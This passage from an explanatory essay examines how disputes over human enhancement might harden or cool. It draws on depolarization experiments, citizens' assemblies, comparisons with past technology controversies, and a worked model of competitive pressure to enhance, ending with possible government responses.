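In the largest experiment, reported in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short online interventions on 32,059 American partisans. They chose the interventions from 252 ideas submitted through an open call. They measured hostility by asking how warmly participants felt towards the other party and by giving them 50 cents to divide with one of its supporters.

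Twenty-three of the 25 interventions reduced hostility between the parties, by an average of 5.0 points on a 100-point scale. Hostility had taken about eight years to rise by that much. The table shows some of the interventions.

| Intervention | Reduction in hostility (points) |
|---|---|
| Video of people bonding despite political disagreement | 10.5 |
| Article telling partisans that most people in both parties are tired of conflict | 10.2 |
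| Questions followed by evidence of how much the parties agree on policy | 3.4 |
| Article saying that one's own party will keep dominating politics | No reduction |

Telling people what they agreed on did less to cool conflict than introducing them to a likeable stranger or appealing to a shared identity. This suggests that, in a dispute over enhancement, introducing people to someone likeable with an implant would help more than telling them that both sides support treating dementia.

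When Voelkel and colleagues followed up ten interventions, including the seven strongest, about two weeks later, only around 32 percent of the reduction in hostility remained. Interventions that did more to reduce hostility were no more likely to reduce support for partisan violence (the correlation was −0.02), and three that made people warmer towards the other party also increased their support for undemocratic practices. So a campaign could reduce the third level of division without reducing the fourth.

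In other experiments, the effects faded even faster. In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) combined 77 interventions from 25 studies and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) reports that three-quarters of the effect was gone after a week, which would leave a little over one point, and that almost all of it was gone after two weeks. The researchers then tested several interventions at once on 3,500 people and repeated interventions on more than 5,000. Neither approach made the effects significantly larger or longer-lasting. The megastudy's result may have been slightly better because its follow-up covered mainly the strongest interventions.

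Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested a mechanism especially relevant to enhancement. They had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue with an AI chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured affective polarization as the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Compared with talking to a chatbot that played a member of their own party and agreed with them, talking to one that played an opponent and agreed reduced the gap by 5.3 points, or 11 percent of its starting level. Talking to one that played a member of their own party and disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly by making them less fond of their own side.

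People kept their own positions on the issue but came to think the parties were closer together. Perceived disagreement fell by 19 percent after a conversation with an agreeable opponent. When Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, nearly every effect had disappeared. Only those who had talked to a dissenter from their own party still saw that party as further from their own view.

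As long as views on enhancement cut across the parties, people should encounter such surprises in ordinary life. A Republican who dislikes embryo selection will keep meeting Democrats who dislike it too. The experiments used a single conversation. Repeated encounters with real friends might have more lasting effects, though the failure of repeated interventions is a reason for caution. Sorting would also make those encounters rarer, as in the worked example.

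### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies are slower and more demanding. Randomly selected members of the public hear evidence, discuss it for several days or weekends, and vote. From November 2016 to April 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, considered the country's constitutional restriction on abortion. Sixty-four percent of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters voted to repeal the restriction.

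The assembly probably changed fewer minds than this sequence suggests. Polls already showed support for looser laws, and many people had been moved by the death of Savita Halappanavar in 2012, after a hospital refused her an abortion during a miscarriage. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, most voters said they had decided long before the campaign. The assembly may have had more effect on politicians, who could adopt a proposal from ordinary people instead of writing one themselves. An assembly also does not guarantee public agreement. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed another assembly's recommendations, although the government had changed the wording.

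No one has measured well whether the Irish assembly reduced hostility, but a similar American event did reduce it. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 randomly selected voters to Texas for a long weekend of discussion. Democrats and Republicans each became roughly 13 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, more than twice the megastudy's average effect. About a year later, the participants still voted differently from a comparison group, which suggests that deliberation can have lasting effects but does not show that the warmth lasted.

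Reaching everyone who did not attend is difficult. In a survey experiment before Ireland's 2018 referendum on blasphemy, Jane Suiter and colleagues found that reading about an assembly's work increased people's knowledge and, in some versions, their empathy for the other side. Giving people a summary costs much less than bringing them to Texas for a weekend, but its effects could fade as quickly as those of other short interventions.

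In 2022, Britain held a citizens' jury on editing embryos to prevent serious disease, the issue closest to enhancement. Most of the 21 jurors, all of whom had personal experience of genetic conditions, wanted the government to consider changing the law to allow such editing. They were not typical of the public, and they did not have to decide about intelligence. Citizens' assemblies seem best suited to finding a limit, as Warnock's committee did, though Parliament took six years to accept that limit.

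### The cases compared

Visible beneficiaries distinguish the hard cases from the mild ones better than religion does. Most people could easily identify who benefited from IVF, cochlear implants and weight-loss drugs, but not who benefited from any of the technologies whose disputes hardened. Party conflict also matters, but it is less clearly a cause, because politicians may avoid subjects that are already cooling. Knowing how each dispute ended can influence how someone fills in the table, and eleven cases are too few for precise estimates.

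On these answers, selecting embryos to avoid a fatal childhood disease looks more like IVF, while selecting them for intelligence looks more like abortion.

| Case | Parties on opposing sides? | Could objectors opt out? | Visible beneficiaries? | Moral or religious identity? | Compromise or substitute? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion (US) | Yes, from about 1980 | Yes, but it did not meet their objection | Rarely | Strong | Rejected by activists | Hardened |
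| Nuclear power (West Germany) | Yes, until 2011 | No | No | Environmental and democratic | Other energy sources | Hard for decades, then largely settled |
| GM crops (Europe) | Mostly no | Hard at first | No | Some | Ordinary crops | Hardened, now softening |
| GM crops (US) | No | Yes | Mainly farmers | Weak | Organic food and labels | Stayed mild |
| Covid-19 vaccines (US) | Yes | Not easily under mandates | Rarely | Mostly political | Testing, in some places | Hardened |
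| IVF and embryo research (Britain) | No | Yes, but it did not meet their objection | Yes | Strong for a minority | 14-day limit | Cooled |
| IVF (US) | On embryos' legal status, but not on IVF | Yes, but it did not meet their objection | Yes | Strong for a minority | No national one | Cooled, partly returned in 2024 |
| Embryonic stem cells (US) | Yes, with Republicans divided | Yes, but it did not meet their objection | Only hoped for | Strong | Reprogrammed adult cells | Faded |
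| Smallpox vaccination (England) | Mostly no | Not until 1898 | Rarely | Some | Conscience clause | Cooled |
| Cochlear implants | No | Adults could; parents chose for children | Yes | Strong | Implants alongside sign language | Cooled, partly moved to schooling |
| Weight-loss drugs (US) | No | Yes | Yes | Weak | Diet and exercise | No camps formed |

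## How competition could make refusing enhancement costly

In most of the conflicts that eased, people could avoid the technology without giving up much. Nobody loses a promotion for refusing a weight-loss drug, for example. But refusing an enhancement could put people at a much greater disadvantage if they had to compete with enhanced people, even if no law or employer required it. People who now tolerate enhancement in others might then want to stop it.

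### Positional and absolute benefits

A positional benefit comes from being ahead of others and shrinks when others gain the same ability. In *Enhancement and Equality* (2012), the philosopher Greg Bognar gives height as an example. Taller people earn more on average, so parents might pay for a therapy that makes their child tall. If all parents did this, no child would gain an advantage and the parents would have paid for nothing. An absolute benefit, such as resistance to disease, keeps its value however many other people have it.

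Most enhancements would offer both kinds of benefit. The law student would enjoy remembering what she reads even if all her classmates had implants, but she would lose her advantage in the exam. Health is partly positional too, because people who are rarely ill compete better for jobs. Enhancement might also help other people, even those who refused it. Bognar cites Allen Buchanan's argument that a large number of cleverer people could accomplish things that a few could not.

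### One hundred candidates for twenty posts

Suppose 100 people compete for 20 posts worth 50 each, and enhancement costs 8. Enhanced candidates always beat unenhanced ones, and candidates of the same kind have equal chances. The posts are worth 1,000 in total, so each person expects 10 on average if nobody is enhanced.

| | Each enhanced person expects | Each unenhanced person expects | Total for all 100 |
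|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enhances | – | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everybody enhances | 2 | – | 200 |
| 72 enhance, 28 refuse on principle | 5.9 | 0 | 424 |

Bognar describes this competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. In his example, if everybody enhances, they have the same chances as before but are each 8 poorer. Yet the last unenhanced person would get 0 by refusing, but 2 by enhancing. Bognar adds that the same price hurts poor families more, because they have better uses for the money.

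The third row uses the share of never-adopters in the 2025 experiment. The 72 enhanced people split the 1,000, so each gets 13.9, or 5.9 after paying for the enhancement. A refuser has more to gain from a ban that everyone obeyed, which would give her 10, than from giving in, after which she would expect about 5.7.

Before anyone has paid for an implant, the 72 should want a ban too, since it would raise what they expect from 5.9 to 10. Once they have their implants, they can't recover the 8 they paid, and they expect 13.9 from the competition. A ban that made them switch the implants off would reduce this to 10. Support for a ban could therefore be broadest before the technology spreads, and many early supporters could later oppose it.

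The example also exaggerates the pressure to enhance by assuming that enhanced candidates always win. If enhancement raised a person's chances of getting a post by only 50 percent, the 28 refusers would expect 7.4 each, and the 72 enhanced people only 3.0 each after the price of enhancement. With that many people enhanced, enhancement would have to roughly triple a person's chances to be worth the price. The 2.5 IQ points that embryo selection might add probably wouldn't do that, although parents might pay for them anyway.

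### When enhancement also raises output

Suppose each enhanced person also produces extra output worth 12. If everybody enhances, each person expects 14, up from the original 10. The outcome for the 28 refusers depends on who gets the extra output.

| | Each of the 72 enhanced expects | Each of the 28 refusers expects |
|---|---|---|
| No extra output | 5.9 | 0 |
| Enhanced people keep the extra 12 | 17.9 | 0 |
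| All 100 share the extra output equally | 14.5 | 8.6 |

Even with equal sharing, refusers are slightly worse off than if nobody had enhanced. Enhancement makes the group as a whole richer once each enhanced person produces more than 8 extra, but refusers don't break even until that figure reaches about 13.9. A country could therefore gain from enhancement and divide the gains fairly, but still leave refusers with a legitimate grievance.

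Bognar also considers enhancements that do more damage as more people use them, for instance by weakening social solidarity. In his second model, two people compete for a prize worth 1. If both enhance, each gets (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the social damage. When c is above 1, only 1/c of people end up enhancing, so half the population would remain unenhanced if c were 2, and three-quarters if c were 4. Bognar expects the enhanced group to come mostly from the better-off, who can bear the risks. The public would then divide into users and non-users largely by wealth, regardless of people's views on human nature.

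### Parents who buy what they would ban

In *From Chance to Choice* (2026), the economists Giovanni Immordino and Fabrizio Panebianco model parents who weigh the advantage enhancement would give their child in the job market against moral objections, which are stronger for some parents than for others. Access to enhancement is also unequal in the model. Immordino and colleagues summarise the result as showing that parents' reasons for adopting an enhancement need not match their views on legalising it, because one child's enhancement affects other children's job prospects.

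Suppose a mother among the 72 in the worked example feels moral discomfort equivalent to a loss of 4. She still enhances her child, because 5.9 minus 4 leaves 1.9, which is better than nothing. But she would vote for a ban, which would give her child 10 and spare her the discomfort. Conversely, a father who would never enhance his own child might want enhancement to be legal if enhanced workers produced enough for everyone to share.

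In *Researching the future of inequality*, an interview with the Stone Centre at UCL, Immordino said that wide adoption could make society more equal, but that otherwise "we end up with two unequal subspecies". He also expects moral concern to fade as people see others using a technology. If he is right, the number of refusers would shrink as enhancement spread. The model shows that parents could buy something they would like to ban. How many would do so depends on the size of the job advantage.

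### Evidence that people feel pressure

The best evidence comes from parents deciding whether to buy AI tools for their children. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked more than 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription. Parents offered more when they believed more teenagers were using AI, and social forces raised what they would pay by over 60 percent. Information about possible harms lowered parents' opinion of AI and made them more willing to ban it in schools, but did not reduce what they would pay.

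Learning that other teenagers used AI barely changed parents' opinion of its quality, so they were probably responding to pressure rather than taking its popularity as a recommendation. According to Chicago Booth, these parents saw AI as more socially necessary than beneficial. They closely resemble the mother who buys an enhancement but would vote to ban it. But paying for an AI subscription is a much smaller step than editing an embryo, and a parent can cancel it.

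In a 2008 reader poll by the journal Nature, 86 percent of about 1,400 respondents thought healthy children under 16 should face restrictions on taking drugs that improve concentration. Yet a third of respondents said they would feel pressure to give the drugs to their own children if others at school were taking them. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures are only a rough guide.

People can feel pressure to take a drug even if it doesn't work. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults three common study drugs and a placebo on different occasions, then set them difficult puzzles. On the drugs, people worked harder but were no more likely to find the best solution than on the placebo. A student who sees classmates taking pills before an exam may still be afraid not to take them.

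Sport shows what can happen when an enhancement does work. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships, using a method that concealed individual answers, and estimated that about 44 percent had doped in the past year. Only around 0.5 percent of drug tests at the championships were positive. Athletes who stay clean can also face hostility. The French cyclist Christophe Bassons, who spoke openly about doping during the 1999 Tour de France, was shunned by other riders and left the race early. Sport is an extreme case because nearly all its rewards depend on how competitors rank against each other, and Bassons also risked exposing his rivals' doping.

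Employers have so far put little pressure on workers to change their bodies. In 2017, about 50 of the 80 employees at Three Square Market, a Wisconsin company, volunteered for hand implants that opened doors and paid for snacks. Employers have pushed much harder for workers to use AI. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said in 2025 that he had fired engineers who had not started using AI coding tools and had no good reason for it.

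Frascaria and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg has speculated that people without AI glasses may be at a disadvantage, and that Elon Musk promotes Neuralink as a way for people to process more information. Both men have a commercial interest in these products, but their warnings may still matter, since Swiss worries about pressure to adopt such technologies held steady between 2023 and 2025 while other worries eased.

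### AI could raise the pressure or remove it

AI could make enhancements better and cheaper while making ordinary abilities seem inadequate. *Catching Up or Falling Behind?* (2026), a talk based on hundreds of millions of American job postings, reports that lower-skilled occupations face the greatest demands for new skills. Workers in rural areas and small firms have to make larger leaps in skill to stay employed. Rural Americans are more religious than average, so some of the people under the most pressure to catch up may be among the least willing to enhance themselves.

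Resentment could grow if the rich seemed to escape this pressure. An opinion column in The Manila Times (2026) warns that billionaires could use biology to protect their economic privileges just as AI puts other people out of work.

But AI may eventually outperform both enhanced and unenhanced workers. In the worked example, enhancing all 100 people costs 800, so everyone has a reason to enhance only while the posts are together worth more than that. If AI reduced their total value from 1,000 to 400, no more than 50 people could enhance without losing money on average. If each post were worth less than the 8 it costs to enhance one person, nobody would enhance to get one.

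The pressure could still increase if AI left a few extremely valuable jobs. Five posts worth 300 each would be worth 1,500 in total, more than the original twenty. Lawyers might then compete harder to be one of the few people supervising the machines. The effect of AI therefore depends on how much employers will still pay for human ability, not just on the number of jobs.

The timing suggests that AI will eventually weaken the job motive for enhancement more than it strengthens it. Developers release better AI models every few months, whereas a brain implant needs years of trials and a child born from an edited embryo needs about twenty years to reach working age. Over the next decade, workers are more likely to feel pressure to use AI tools, which require no surgery, than to enhance themselves. An implant that let healthy people work better with AI could change this.

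People would still compete with one another after machines had surpassed them. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still play in tournaments and cheat in them. Parents could likewise pay for enhancements that raise a child's chances of getting a university place or an attractive partner. But the pressure to enhance would be weaker if people no longer competed for jobs, because a rival's advantage at chess is easier to ignore than one that threatens your income.

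### Heritable change and separate communities

Heritable enhancement could extend an advantage across generations. Immordino points out that an enhanced person who earns more can pass on both the altered genes and the money. Bognar thinks a gap between two large groups would be worse than one between a tiny elite and everyone else. Either gap could last much longer than one created by implants, which children would not inherit.

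The genetic part of the advantage would fade if the groups intermarried. If edits with many small effects added 10 points to a trait, a child with one edited and one unedited parent would inherit about 5 points on average, and a grandchild would inherit about 2.5 if that child also married someone unedited. A biological divide would last only if people married mostly within their own group for generations. People already tend to marry others with a similar education, which would slow the mixing, but very little mixing or separation could happen by 2050.

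Enhanced people may not keep their advantage. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) describes an "enhanced rat race", in which rapid progress allows each generation of enhanced people to outcompete the previous one. A child selected as an embryo in 2025 could be at a disadvantage to children edited in 2040. She might then have more in common with people who were never enhanced than with her younger rivals.

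Communities that refuse a technology can last if they stop competing with people who use it. The Amish, who number about 400,000 in North America, restrict cars, grid electricity and many other technologies according to how they affect community life. About 85 percent of their children join the church as adults. They run their own schools and help one another with medical bills. Many work in farming or small businesses that don't require a degree, so they don't compete for jobs like the twenty posts in the worked example.

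The Amish are also selective about what they refuse. Many Amish families accept genetic testing and advanced treatment for inherited diseases at the Clinic for Special Children in Pennsylvania. A community could reject the law student's memory implant but accept one for a grandmother with dementia. The Amish don't campaign to ban other people's cars, which shows that deep and lasting refusal can be peaceful.

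But their way of life would be hard to copy. It depends on large families, trusted churches, customers outside the community and legal exemptions. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's formal schooling after eighth grade. Most opponents of enhancement live in ordinary towns and want their children to become accountants and doctors, so they would have to keep competing.

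Outsiders also resent a group's separation more when they think it burdens them. Many ultra-Orthodox Jewish men in Israel long avoided military service to study religious texts, and the country's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the government had to draft them. People who refused a memory implant would burden others far less, though a government that relied on enhanced workers' taxes might eventually see the refusers as a burden.

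### How governments could respond

Subsidies would help people who want an enhancement but can't afford it, but they could make refusers worse off. If all 100 people in the original example split the bill for the 72 enhancements equally, each would pay about 5.8. The enhanced would then expect 8.1, while the refusers would expect to lose 5.8, having paid for an advantage that other people used against them.

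Bognar prefers widening access to imposing limits in many cases, and the argument is much stronger for absolute benefits. Subsidising disease resistance could help everyone, including refusers who would otherwise catch the disease. Public opinion may also depend on who benefits. In the 2025 experiment, support for a ban was about 5 percentage points lower for a memory implant that would mainly help workers with high-school-level skills than for skin treatments. Readers of that version were also no more worried that it would hinder social mobility.

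Sharing the extra output would do more for refusers than subsidising implants. In the second table, equal sharing raised what they expected from 0 to 8.6. Politicians would probably have to share the output through ordinary taxes and public services, because respondents in the experiment were less willing to tax users of a memory technology than users of a skin treatment. *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era* goes further, arguing that enhancement is acceptable only if social changes prevent it from unjustifiably harming others.

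Governments could also protect refusers directly by giving them separate competitions. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Arguing in My Spare Time, No. 5.08*, suggests letting students swear that they took no preparation course for the SAT, an American college entrance test, and scoring them in a separate pool. He admits that somebody would have to spy on students to catch liars. In the worked example, reserving 28 percent of the posts for refusers would give them 10 each and leave the enhanced with 2, so everyone would prefer to refuse.

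That might suit law school admissions, but patients would object if a hospital turned away a better surgeon because she had an implant. Laws against forced implants, which several states already have, avoid this problem. They would protect a worker who refused an implant from being fired for it, though she could still lose a promotion to a colleague who performed better.

Governments may face demands to make enhancement compulsory for children. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026), whose author works for a neurotechnology company, argues that if there were a sufficiently safe and accessible way to develop the capacities children need, providing it could become an obligation, which society might enforce as it does education. The essay says present evidence falls far short of what such an obligation would require. If a government did impose one, parents who had quietly declined enhancement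 would have to comply, seek an exemption like the one the Amish won, or fight the law, as opponents of vaccine mandates did.
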